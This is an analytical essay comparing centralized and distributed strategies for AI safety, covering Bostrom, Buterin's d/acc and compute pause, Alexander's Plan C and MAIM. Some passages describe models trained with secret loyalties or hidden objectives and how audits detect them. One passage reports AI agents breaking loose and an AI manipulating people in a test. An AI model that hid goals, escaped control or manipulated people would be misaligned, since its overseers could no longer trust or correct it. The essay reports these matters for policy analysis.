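| Many small harms | Much worse global warming | Each polluter gains more than it loses |
| A hidden danger | An experiment with a catastrophic side effect | Well-meaning researchers go ahead |

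AI could belong in more than one row. A model that helped anyone design a deadly virus would make destruction easy. Two countries that each feared the other's superintelligence would have a reason to attack first. An AI whose developers wrongly believed it was safe would be a hidden danger.

Bostrom doubts that people can stop technological progress altogether or remove every dangerous motive, so he concentrates on the other two gaps, policing and global governance. Policing would have to be almost perfect. If one person in ten million would destroy civilization if they could, a world of 8 billion has 800 such people. If the police have an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, their chance of stopping all 800 is about 0.03%. Raising the chance for each person to 99.99% raises the chance of stopping them all to 92%. Protective technology would have to be just as reliable, unless it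 also made each attack much less deadly.

Bostrom illustrates what such policing might involve with an imagined "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they come in, and if something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can send the police. The names are deliberately Orwellian, and Bostrom isn't recommending that anyone build the system now. The system wouldn't stop a government from launching a first strike, so he thinks the world may also need effective global governance, meaning a way to make even the great powers keep an agreement.

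### Why the cure could be permanent

Bostrom accepts that these powers could produce a tyranny, and that building a surveillance system is risky even if nobody means to switch it on. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explains why a global tyranny might last much longer than earlier ones. Totalitarian regimes have often ended when a new leader lost faith in the system, partly from seeing that other countries were richer and freer. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare, and better surveillance would help rulers find doubters before they rose to power. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

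Suppose the yearly chance of a black-ball catastrophe is 0.1%, or about 10% over a century. If global surveillance halves that chance but adds a 0.05% yearly chance of a permanent tyranny, the total risk stays the same. Nobody knows the real figures. Still, a permanent tyranny, like a black-ball catastrophe, needs to happen only once, so Bostrom's remedy is open to much the same objection as d/acc.

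AI could make such a tyranny easier to establish. Coups succeed fairly often even when they need many people's help. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a small group stage a coup with far less help.

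The most obvious danger is an AI workforce loyal to whoever is in charge. It would leave no soldiers or officials to refuse an illegal order, which Buterin also feared about robot armies.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A senior employee at an AI company might train a model to behave normally while secretly serving that employee's interests. If the model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Years later, an army might buy a planning system without knowing that it had this loyalty. The advisory software that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted for command centers would be a good place to hide one.

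The third danger is exclusive access. The head of a company or government might keep the strongest model for a small circle while everyone else used older ones. Thousands of copies of that model could then work on hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and the rest of society would have nothing comparable to check what they were doing.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend public rules on what AI systems may do for their owners, independent audits for secret loyalties, and access to powerful systems for several bodies that can check one another. This approach falls between the two models because it relies on institutions but doesn't give any one of them sole access to the best tools.

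Audits seem to work if the auditors have enough access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only chat with the model as a customer would, failed. A company that lets outsiders test its finished product but not inspect it therefore offers rather weak protection against this kind of coup. The teams knew there was something to find, which makes an audit easier.

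### What Buterin added in 2025

By January 2025 Buterin had accepted that if AI might match humans in about three years and far surpass them three years after that, people would have to slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up defense. In *d/acc: one year later*, he considers legal liability first.

He sees good reasons to hold users liable, since they decide what an AI does. User liability would also encourage tools that keep people in control, which he prefers to AI that acts on its own. But a user may be anonymous or have no money, so he also considers deployers, who run a model for other people, and developers, who train it. Developers are easier to find and know more about the model. However, an open-source developer can't control what strangers do with a published model, so a strict rule might stop people from sharing useful work.

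Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, a thousandth of that. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay for the collapse of civilization. Liability should help considerably with ordinary accidents and misuse, and some of the precautions it encourages would also reduce extreme risks.

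If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work in an emergency could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless a built-in component received new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

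The cut would gain a limited time. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, better methods would make up for a 90% cut in 27 months and a 99% cut in 53. It would probably take longer in practice, because researchers use a lot of computing power to find better methods.

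### How much power the three signers would have

This brings back a central authority with a power that no organization has today. It would still be much narrower than the one Bostrom describes. The three bodies could only let industrial chips run or stop them. They couldn't read anyone's messages, decide what an AI may say, or control the chips in a laptop.

Because all three signatures are necessary, any one body could impose a pause. That makes the system quick to react but prone to false alarms.

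| Rule | Chance of a pause in a real emergency | Chance of a mistaken pause in a normal year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One refusal is enough | 97.3% | 5.9% |
| Two refusals are necessary | 78.4% | 0.1% |

The table assumes that each body independently refuses to sign 70% of the time in a real emergency and 2% of the time in a normal year. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be far worse than an unnecessary pause should prefer Buterin's rule. Hospitals and power companies that depend on AI might not prefer it. The three bodies would also have to decide how long a mistaken pause should last.

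Buterin would guard against abuse by making the pause all-or-nothing. The signatures wouldn't name particular machines, so the same ones would work for every chip, and the signers couldn't shut down a rival's data centers while keeping their own side's running. Buterin expects AI regulation generally to exempt the armed forces, and a law ordering companies to switch off their chips would probably do the same. The signature check would work the same way on every chip, including those the military owns.

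This deals well with favoritism, but one of the bodies could still threaten to halt everyone's AI unless governments gave it what it wanted. The threat would be less credible if a halt would also hurt the body's own members, but a body whose members owned few AI chips would have little to lose.

A pause also raises the reward for cheating, an objection Buterin himself made in 2023 to slowing technology down. Suppose 10% of the world's computing power escapes the controls, including 3% of the total that one government secretly owns. That government's share of the computing power still running rises from 3% to 30%. Buterin suggests random inspections. Industrial data centers are easier to find than a small laboratory because they are large and use a lot of electricity, but inspectors would still need access to military sites, where governments are least willing to admit them.

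The pause also takes time to prepare, and this seems to me the hardest problem for a proposal meant to answer short timelines.

Chips made before the rule wouldn't contain the new component. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, those older chips will still make up an eighth of it after three years. A 90% cut would therefore be impossible for more than three years unless governments also seized, modified or switched off the old chips. A country that wanted to be able to make this cut by 2030 would have to start fitting the component almost at once, before most people were convinced they needed it.

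Many people in the AI industry now want a way to slow or pause AI development. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic said in June that a real pause would require major companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Stan reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government in July for tools to slow AI down if necessary.

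### If the pause never comes

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander considered what safety-minded AI companies should do if they can't get a pause. In *Against SURA*, he criticized an answer he thought was becoming too popular among people worried about AI, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which he abbreviated as SURA.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing. Employees who take it seriously must quit, even if they work on safety or think their employer is better than its competitors. Countries that take it seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever their rivals do. Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

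His own first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. If that fails, he would like the most safety-minded companies to agree on a pause among themselves. He stressed this order in his reply to Buterin, which Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes at length. He calls work toward a global pause Plan A. Plan C covers the worlds in which nobody achieves one, and in Buterin's summary it has four steps:

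1. Safety-minded companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Alexander thinks Plan A probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures that go well will have relied on Plan C. He therefore wants people to work for a global pause without weakening the companies they would need if it failed. If every careful engineer resigned, the race would continue without them. Decker defends the economic part of this argument. Safety takes money and time, and a company can spend more of both if it has a lead over its competitors and some market power.

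A recent breakthrough in code-breaking offers Plan C some support. After US agencies and major technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody anticipated. He thinks some of the results could be terrifying, especially if American companies' closed models didn't have a large lead. Having a few leaders is an advantage here because a company that discovers a dangerous ability first can warn defenders before anyone else has it.

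The plan depends on the leading company actually caring about safety. Critics often say that AI companies talk about extinction to win favorable regulation or raise their share price. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that the leaders will stop at the right moment when competitors are a few months behind and investors are waiting.

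Hendrycks and colleagues proposed their tools for political leaders and command centers, but Plan C puts a private company in that role. Voters can remove a minister who makes a terrible decision, but not a company's board. Governments can still regulate the company, and its customers can leave.

### Buterin's case against Plan C

Buterin published *Contra Scott on SURA* on November 28. He has admired Alexander since his teens, and much of the essay uses Alexander's earlier writing to argue against Plan C. In the 2010s Alexander argued that people should prefer "asymmetric" weapons, which work better for those who are right. Logical debate is asymmetric because true claims usually have better evidence, while violence is symmetric because it works just as well for bad people.

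A race to superintelligence is symmetric in this sense. Anyone with enough money, chips and engineers can enter, and the fastest will win. Buterin also takes a moral test from Alexander, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company that considers itself the most responsible decides to race, they create the race they all say they fear. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalist calls for America to dominate AI, although he finds Plan C's tone much wiser.

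According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin also objects that Plan C depends on three uncertain judgments: that very advanced AI can be aligned, that companies' safety promises will survive intense competition, and that rival laboratories will cooperate after one of them has pulled ahead. If several laboratories follow the plan, each may see the others as a danger, which could start an arms race among the companies that call themselves safe.

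This last objection seems strong to me. Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B and six months ahead of the nearest careless competitor. If A trusts B to pause too, they have six months to work on safety. Otherwise A has only one month before B may release something A considers dangerous. A company's useful lead is therefore its lead over the nearest competitor it distrusts. Building a lead over careless companies achieves very little without the agreement in step two. Alexander accepts in his reply that the careful companies might fail to reach that agreement.

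Buterin thinks Plan C reflects a shift among AI thinkers around San Francisco from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. EconoTimes reports that he contrasts this with open-source software and with internet protocols that anyone could use without permission. The people who built those asked how everyone could share a technology, while people in AI increasingly ask which company, country or elite should control it. The coalition can keep shrinking, from humanity to one country, then to a few of its companies, then to the executives of the leading company.

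Buterin doubts that promises to share the benefits would fix this. A national program to distribute AI wealth could mainly help citizens of the country where the company is based, and most people elsewhere would have no legal claim to it. Alexander could reasonably answer that even an unfair share of a good future is better than a disaster. But foreign governments that expect to be left out have a reason to build their own AI, or to steal or attack the leader's, and any of these would shorten the lead that Plan C needs.

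### What he would do instead

Buterin would combine widely available models with shared defensive tools, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. He has some sympathy for Chinese and other laboratories that publish open-weight models, because these models reduce the advantage of closed companies and are available to ordinary defenders. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that spreading AI widely makes people safer. Both positions are easier to justify for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to repair their systems, than for pandemics, where a model could tell anyone how to cause one.

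EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) also mentions splitting model weights among Buterin's proposals. If institutions in several countries each held part of the weights, none of them could run the model alone.

Secret sharing, an old cryptographic method, shows how this could work. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Someone picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives one point on it to each of three countries: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two countries can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One country alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. In practice the secret would be the key that decrypts the weights, and the designers could choose how many holders must combine their shares, such as three out of five.

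Split weights would stop one company from releasing or misusing a finished model on its own. They are less useful during training, when the company needs the whole model on its own computers. Anyone who puts the pieces together can also copy the result, unless the model runs only on secure hardware that the holders jointly control. The approach resembles Buterin's hardware pause, since both replace trust in one organization with trust that several won't conspire. Against the most extreme risks, Buterin's alternative to one central organization is several that need one another's permission, which is much less distributed than a defense like classroom air filters.

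All of this would take time to build, so the proposals don't fully answer Alexander's challenge, which was what to do without that time. If a careless company is six months from superintelligence, sharing tools with defenders will help somewhat, but an international body to hold the keys will still be at the planning stage.

### Surrender, or refusing to build the bomb

In his reply, Alexander compares SURA to surrendering unilaterally. He would like countries to avoid war, but wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert. He would welcome a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one country to give them up while its enemies kept theirs. He makes the same point about voting for the Democrats, whom he considers the lesser evil, and about staying on Twitter.

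Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what makes AI different. In one of his own comparisons, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction so that it can stop a rival from doing so. In both cases, he thinks the group trying to stop the other also deserves punishment, not a reward.

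The two sets of comparisons differ mainly in what happens when the better side wins. If Ukraine wins, Ukrainians keep their country, but if the better side in Pace's comparisons wins, it holds something that may kill everyone. Alexander's comparisons fit if careful companies can probably make superintelligence safe, and Pace's fit if they probably can't.

Mowshowitz takes a position between them. He agrees that a global pause may fail and that people should prepare for that, which he considers Alexander's best point. But he thinks most of the actions in dispute help both plans. For example, an engineer who resigns publicly may persuade politicians to act and make the remaining companies more careful. He expects extreme versions of SURA to hurt Plan C and reasonable ones to help it slightly, though he isn't sure the reasonable ones would help.

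Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects that few people defend the version of stopping Alexander attacks. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its work on more capable models and move those employees to alignment and products. If other companies don't follow, it resumes the work. He prefers this to a promise to pause once everyone else does. Such a promise would require the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do.

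### Where they really disagree

Alexander's first choice and Buterin's hardware pause would both stop everyone under common rules. Alexander and Buterin disagree about the fallback, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on alignment. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% after a mutual pause and 60% if careless companies win the race, and that a mutual pause will happen only if the careful companies stop first. If they stop and no pause follows, the careless companies win.

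| If the careful companies keep racing | Chance of disaster | Chance of a pause needed to justify stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their caution halves the risk | 30% | 60% |
| Their caution halves the risk, but there is also a 15-point chance that they abuse their power | 45% | 30% |
| Their caution barely helps | 55% | 10% |

Someone who believes the first row should usually support Plan C, because stopping would need a 60% chance of leading to a mutual pause, which is more than the evidence supports. Someone who believes the last row should stop for even a small chance of one. People in this dispute agree about the danger and the value of a global pause, but they can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much a careful company can achieve in a few months.

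In Irving's version, the company pauses for a while and, if it fails to persuade anyone else to pause, starts again with a smaller lead. The chance of disaster might then rise from 30% to 40% instead of 60%. With the figures in the first row, a temporary pause is worth trying if it has a better than one-in-three chance of leading to a mutual one. The larger the company's lead, the less risky the attempt.

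The best available evidence on alignment is discouraging for Plan C, though not decisive. Yudkowsky and colleagues trace the summer's incidents at OpenAI to agents that began breaking loose in May. OpenAI did not explain what had happened until the end of July, and then only partly. Outsiders learned in August that it was worse than the first announcements implied. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they have a reason to stress such failures. But the dates matter because the second step of Plan C requires a company to notice that its AI is becoming dangerous, say so promptly and stop. A better-prepared company might do better, and Alexander would want the most careful company in the lead, which may not be OpenAI. Anthropic also had an incident that July, when its AI manipulated people during a test.

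The risk of abuse of power is a stronger argument for Buterin's side. A company that followed Plan C would have a huge AI workforce that answers to its leaders and sole access to the strongest model, which are two of the three things that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. The third, a secret loyalty in the AI, could be present without the leaders knowing. Alexander can fairly reply that a careless company in the lead would have the same powers and worse intentions. That is a reason to prefer the careful company, but it doesn't make that company's power safe, and its leaders may change or come under government pressure.

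Some precautions make sense whichever row of the table is right. A careful company could let outside auditors inspect its models' parameters and training data now, while it still has equally advanced competitors who would notice if it refused. It could also publish the warning signs that would make it stop, and agree with its nearest competitors on how each would check that the others had stopped too. These steps would slow the company down a little, and they are much easier to take before it has a decisive lead than after.

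## Why the emphasis moved toward distributed defense

Within a year of Buterin's first essay, distributed defense had a name, a startup program and its own day at a conference. Different people made the two proposals, so this growth does not show that people in AI safety changed their minds about who should protect society. None of the four researchers behind the 2021 agenda has become a prominent advocate of d/acc, and the agenda's lead author, Hendrycks, has moved further toward relying on governments.

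### What the 2021 authors did next

In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend its central claim that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They call this Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

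Suppose country B thinks country A's new project has a 50% chance of giving A permanent dominance, which B would count as a loss of 1,000. B's expected loss is then 500. If sabotage were sure to stop the project and B would lose only 100 by it, including from A's retaliation, B's threat to sabotage would be credible. If A believed the threat, it would have little reason to start. But if sabotage would work only a tenth of the time, it would reduce B's expected loss by just 50, less than the 100 B would lose by trying, so A could ignore the threat. Deterrence therefore works best when advanced AI needs a few enormous data centers that rivals can find and damage.

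The strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and for using AI to strengthen a country's economy and military. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Hendrycks founded, presented these ideas to the US government. It asked for stronger export controls on AI chips, technology to verify their location, and a system of licenses and notifications.

Buterin also mentions verifying the location of chips as one way to prepare for a pause. But in *d/acc* he objects that export controls assume "we trust our side, but not the other side". If someone has to limit AI, he wants the same limit for everyone.

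MAIM has something in common with both proposals. Like Buterin, Hendrycks wants to stop any one country from dominating. But under MAIM a few heads of government decide when to attack, and a leader who misreads a rival's intentions could bomb a harmless data center. These leaders would badly need the accurate information that the 2021 agenda was meant to give them.

Buterin was closer to Hendrycks's organization, CAIS, on SB 1047, a California bill that a sister organization of CAIS co-sponsored in 2024. The bill would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and made developers liable if they took too little care. Buterin rejected the common complaint that it threatened open-source AI, since the threshold was so high. But by January 2025, after the governor had vetoed the bill, Buterin thought a rule based on training costs could quickly become useless,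 because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained one of the best models available for about $6 million.

The other 2021 authors mostly continued with technical work. Carlini joined Anthropic in 2025 and helped lead its search for software flaws. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, then moved to a new company, Thinking Machines Lab. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi, Steinhardt and their Berkeley colleagues presented a forecasting system that came close to the accuracy of a human crowd.

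CAIS put its own forecasting bot online that year for anyone to try. The 2021 agenda had proposed such tools for leaders, so this was a small step toward distributed use, though CAIS probably made the bot public just because that was the easiest way to demonstrate it.

### Who took up d/acc

In 2024, Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator with offices in London and San Francisco, based a program on Buterin's essay. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, participants received 12 weeks of living expenses while they looked for cofounders and ideas. In return, the firm got an option to invest $250,000 in each company. It then spent another 12 weeks preparing the founders to raise money elsewhere.

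The firm called the program "def/acc", a name that keeps "defensive" and drops "decentralized". The change may be substantive, because investors make money when a company can charge for its product, which gives these companies a reason to keep their designs private. Matt Clifford, a cofounder of the firm, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. He had co-led the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, so d/acc reached startups partly through someone who was comfortable with central institutions.

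Balvi, the health fund that grew out of Buterin's cryptocurrency, is closer to his original idea because it supports open-source work. Several of its grantees have built businesses on that work, so a company can sometimes make money even after publishing its designs. But Buterin says some important projects will need continuing support.

The conference day took place at Devcon in November 2024. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* listed speakers from Polymarket and Community Notes, and themes ranging from pandemic prevention to technology that connects with the brain. Buterin was pleased that people from very different fields took an interest in one another's work. Admission came with a Devcon ticket, though, so most of the audience had already chosen to attend an Ethereum event.

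The idea has since reached some of the people whose views it opposed. In April 2026 Andreessen's firm posted a debate between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc advocate who posts as Beff Jezos. They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress (a16z, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, 2026).

### Five possible causes

Supporters of distributed defense have offered some explanations for its spread. Buterin gives several in his essays and interviews, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which cites him, gives another. Money may also have contributed, though none of these writers names it as a cause.

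| Possible cause | Date | Who gives it as a reason | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The OpenAI board crisis | November 2023 | Buterin | He held the same views beforehand |
| Falling trust in governments | 2021 to 2023 | Buterin, in part | Trust was already low in 2021 |
| Cheap, capable models | 2022 onward | Bernardi and colleagues | Others saw the same trend and wanted more central control |
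| Money from cryptocurrency | 2021 onward | Nobody | The same money supported central control too |
| A message for builders | 2023 onward | Buterin | Builders only relabeled what they were doing |

The most dramatic explanation for the shift is the OpenAI board crisis. The board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, ten days before Buterin published his essay. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, quotes Buterin's complaint that five "undemocratic and unaccountable" people had made key decisions based on secret information. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, called the essay a specific response to the crisis.

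Roberts instead called *My techno-optimism* a response to Andreessen, and its opening supports that reading. It starts with Andreessen's manifesto, then mentions OpenAI as a place where people were acting out a similar debate. Buterin had also been writing about the dangers of central control since at least 2017, and people compared predictions about AI at a gathering he organized in Montenegro in the spring of 2023. The OpenAI crisis gave him a vivid example and probably more readers, but he would very likely have written something similar without it.

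The crisis also supports the opposite lesson. Altman returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. The board couldn't enforce its decision, so it looks more like a weak center than a dangerous one. Someone who favors stronger institutions could conclude that the board needed a clearer mandate and a duty to explain itself.

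Falling trust in governments doesn't fit the timing of the shift very well. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who trusted the federal government at least most of the time fell from 24% in 2021 to 16% in 2023. It rose to 22% in 2024, while interest in d/acc kept growing. The share had been below 30% since 2007, so most Americans already distrusted their leaders when Hendrycks and colleagues proposed tools for leaders.

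Trust may still explain who supports which model. Wiblin suspected that many people who argue about whether AI could go rogue really disagree about authority. Those who fear Big Brother reject any argument that seems to justify central control, while others accept some control as the lesser evil. Buterin agreed, and in January 2025 he also wrote that many powerful actors were pursuing their own interests more openly than before. That may have strengthened his views, but he had introduced d/acc more than a year earlier.

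The evidence that capable models spread is stronger. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organizations had trained 56 models by 2024 using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually apply to ordinary citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. They conclude that society also has to prepare for models that nobody controls.

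But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang responded to the same danger by asking for tighter control of chips and models. The spread of AI explains why more people became interested in defense, whatever their politics, but not why some of them wanted it to be decentralized. To want that, a person probably also has to distrust the people who would run a centralized defense.

Cryptocurrency helped move the emphasis toward distributed defense. When Wiblin interviewed Buterin in 2024, all the currency on Ethereum was worth about $450 billion, 18 times as much as at their previous interview in 2019. This growth helped Buterin pay for Balvi and gave him a large audience that already liked decentralization.

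However, in 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. In March 2023 the institute organized an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work for at least six months, and governments to step in if the laboratories refused. So money from cryptocurrency also supported people who wanted governments to do more. Cryptocurrency money probably explains how quickly an essay led to grants and events, but not what the essay argued.

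Buterin's message to builders is consistent with both the timing of the shift and the people who responded. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin wrote that the AI safety movement's main message to developers seemed to be "you should just stop". e/acc told them they were already heroes. Buterin told them to build profitable things but choose more carefully what they built. He told 80,000 Hours that a theory can influence what people want to build without first changing the law.

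There is some evidence that the message worked. Wiblin thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly. Entrepreneur First recruited founders by appealing to the essay's ideas. But Nielsen doubted that an appeal to values could overcome a market that pays too little for safety, and Buterin himself has said that people mostly redescribe what they were already doing. Counting the engineers who left other AI work to build defenses would be a good test, but no reliable count exists.

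Buterin told Wiblin that his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome from AI had fallen from about 10% to 8 or 9%, partly because progress had seemed slower than people expected. Growing fear of AI therefore doesn't explain his enthusiasm in 2024.

D/acc's appeal to builders seems to best explain how it spread among programmers and founders. The spread of capable models better explains why researchers and governments took up resilience without adopting Buterin's politics.

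### Work that joins the two models

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and who has them. They trace harm through five steps, in which someone develops an AI ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most work on advanced AI tries to intervene at the first two steps. Adaptation intervenes at the last three, and they call these interventions avoidance, defense and remedy.

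The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making its staff's contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also put false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't tell which information is real.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The total loss is $5 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defense halves the success rate, and remedy halves the loss from each success, the total falls to $625,000. If cheaper AI then multiplies the attempts by ten, the loss rises to $6.25 million, more than the original $5 million. Adaptation therefore has to continue as models spread. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as a cycle of finding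 risks, choosing responses, and checking whether they worked.

The approach uses both Hendrycks's and Buterin's models. Against election manipulation, for example, Community Notes and public education help people judge what they see, while only a government can make interference a crime or rerun a corrupted election. Bernardi and colleagues also cite Buterin in asking governments to encourage AI companies to build defensive systems and provide access to them, so that defenders get a head start. Buterin would probably like the defensive tools more than the dependence on companies to provide them.

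Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, opened a £4 million round of systemic safety grants in October 2024, offering up to £200,000 per project. It invited work on problems such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and unexpected AI failures in finance. The 2021 agenda had used "systemic safety" to mean machine-learning tools for cybersecurity and decision-making, but the grants covered much more.

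In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience together, without saying how it would divide the money. A hundred investments of the size that Entrepreneur First offered would come to $25 million, a thousandth as much.

The foundation also has a conflict of interest. It held about 26% of OpenAI when the company was worth about $500 billion, so a 1% fall in the company's value would have cost the foundation about $1.3 billion. Excellent resilience research could badly hurt the foundation's finances, for example by showing that hospitals should stop relying on OpenAI's models. Independent grant committees would help, as would publishing the results whether or not they favor OpenAI.

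Resilience work still lacks funding and evidence of what works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". According to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), the report also argues that people underinvest in resilience because its benefits are so widely spread.

Measurement might help funders find the gaps. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi et al., 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is and how well it can cope with a shock and adapt. Coping and adapting can conflict. A hospital that quickly restores its old computers after an attack has coped well but may remain just as easy to attack. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* applies the framework to companies and warns that "societal resilience" could become an empty buzzword.

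The move toward distributed defense has relied heavily on money from central funders, including DARPA's software contest, the British grants and the OpenAI Foundation's pledge. This is compatible with d/acc as long as many people can use the results without the funder's permission, but it is harder to reconcile with the hope that such work can grow without rich and powerful sponsors.

### Washington takes more control

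While more people were arguing for distributed defense, the US government was taking more control of the strongest models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not require a license.

On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that, in practice, companies now need the government's permission. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework (*Trump Administration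 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

In a separate dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one.

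In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

A supporter of d/acc can read all this as a warning. A hospital that relied on one of the withdrawn models lost access to it for 19 days through no fault of its own, which wouldn't have happened with an open-weight model. The Pentagon dispute also fits Buterin's fear that governments will exempt their own militaries from rules about AI, since Anthropic was asking for limits on military use. If the government won't explain how its framework works, outsiders can't tell whether it blocks dangerous models or punishes companies that officials dislike.

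A supporter of stronger institutions can reply that somebody has to check models that can break into computers, and that a company racing its competitors shouldn't be the only one checking. Thirty days of early access could give officials time to warn hospitals and power companies. On this view, the problem in 2026 was that institutions were weak, because the government acted without clear public rules. Congress could require the government to publish its tests, give reasons for blocking a model, and let companies appeal quickly to a court. These reforms would make the government's power to withdraw a model harder to abuse, though they wouldn't remove it.

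The release of GPT-5.6 partly supports each side. A short limit gave the government some time to prepare for the model's abilities. But in August Calif used a version of the model to find one of the PHP flaws, so a limit lasting through the summer could have delayed that discovery.

The appeals court's reasoning suggests that both sides distrust central power. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This resembles Buterin's worry about relying on a company that can change or switch off what it provides. Anthropic was worried about what the government would do with the models once it had them. Each wanted protection from the other, but neither could get it while a single company controlled the model and a single government could order it off the market.
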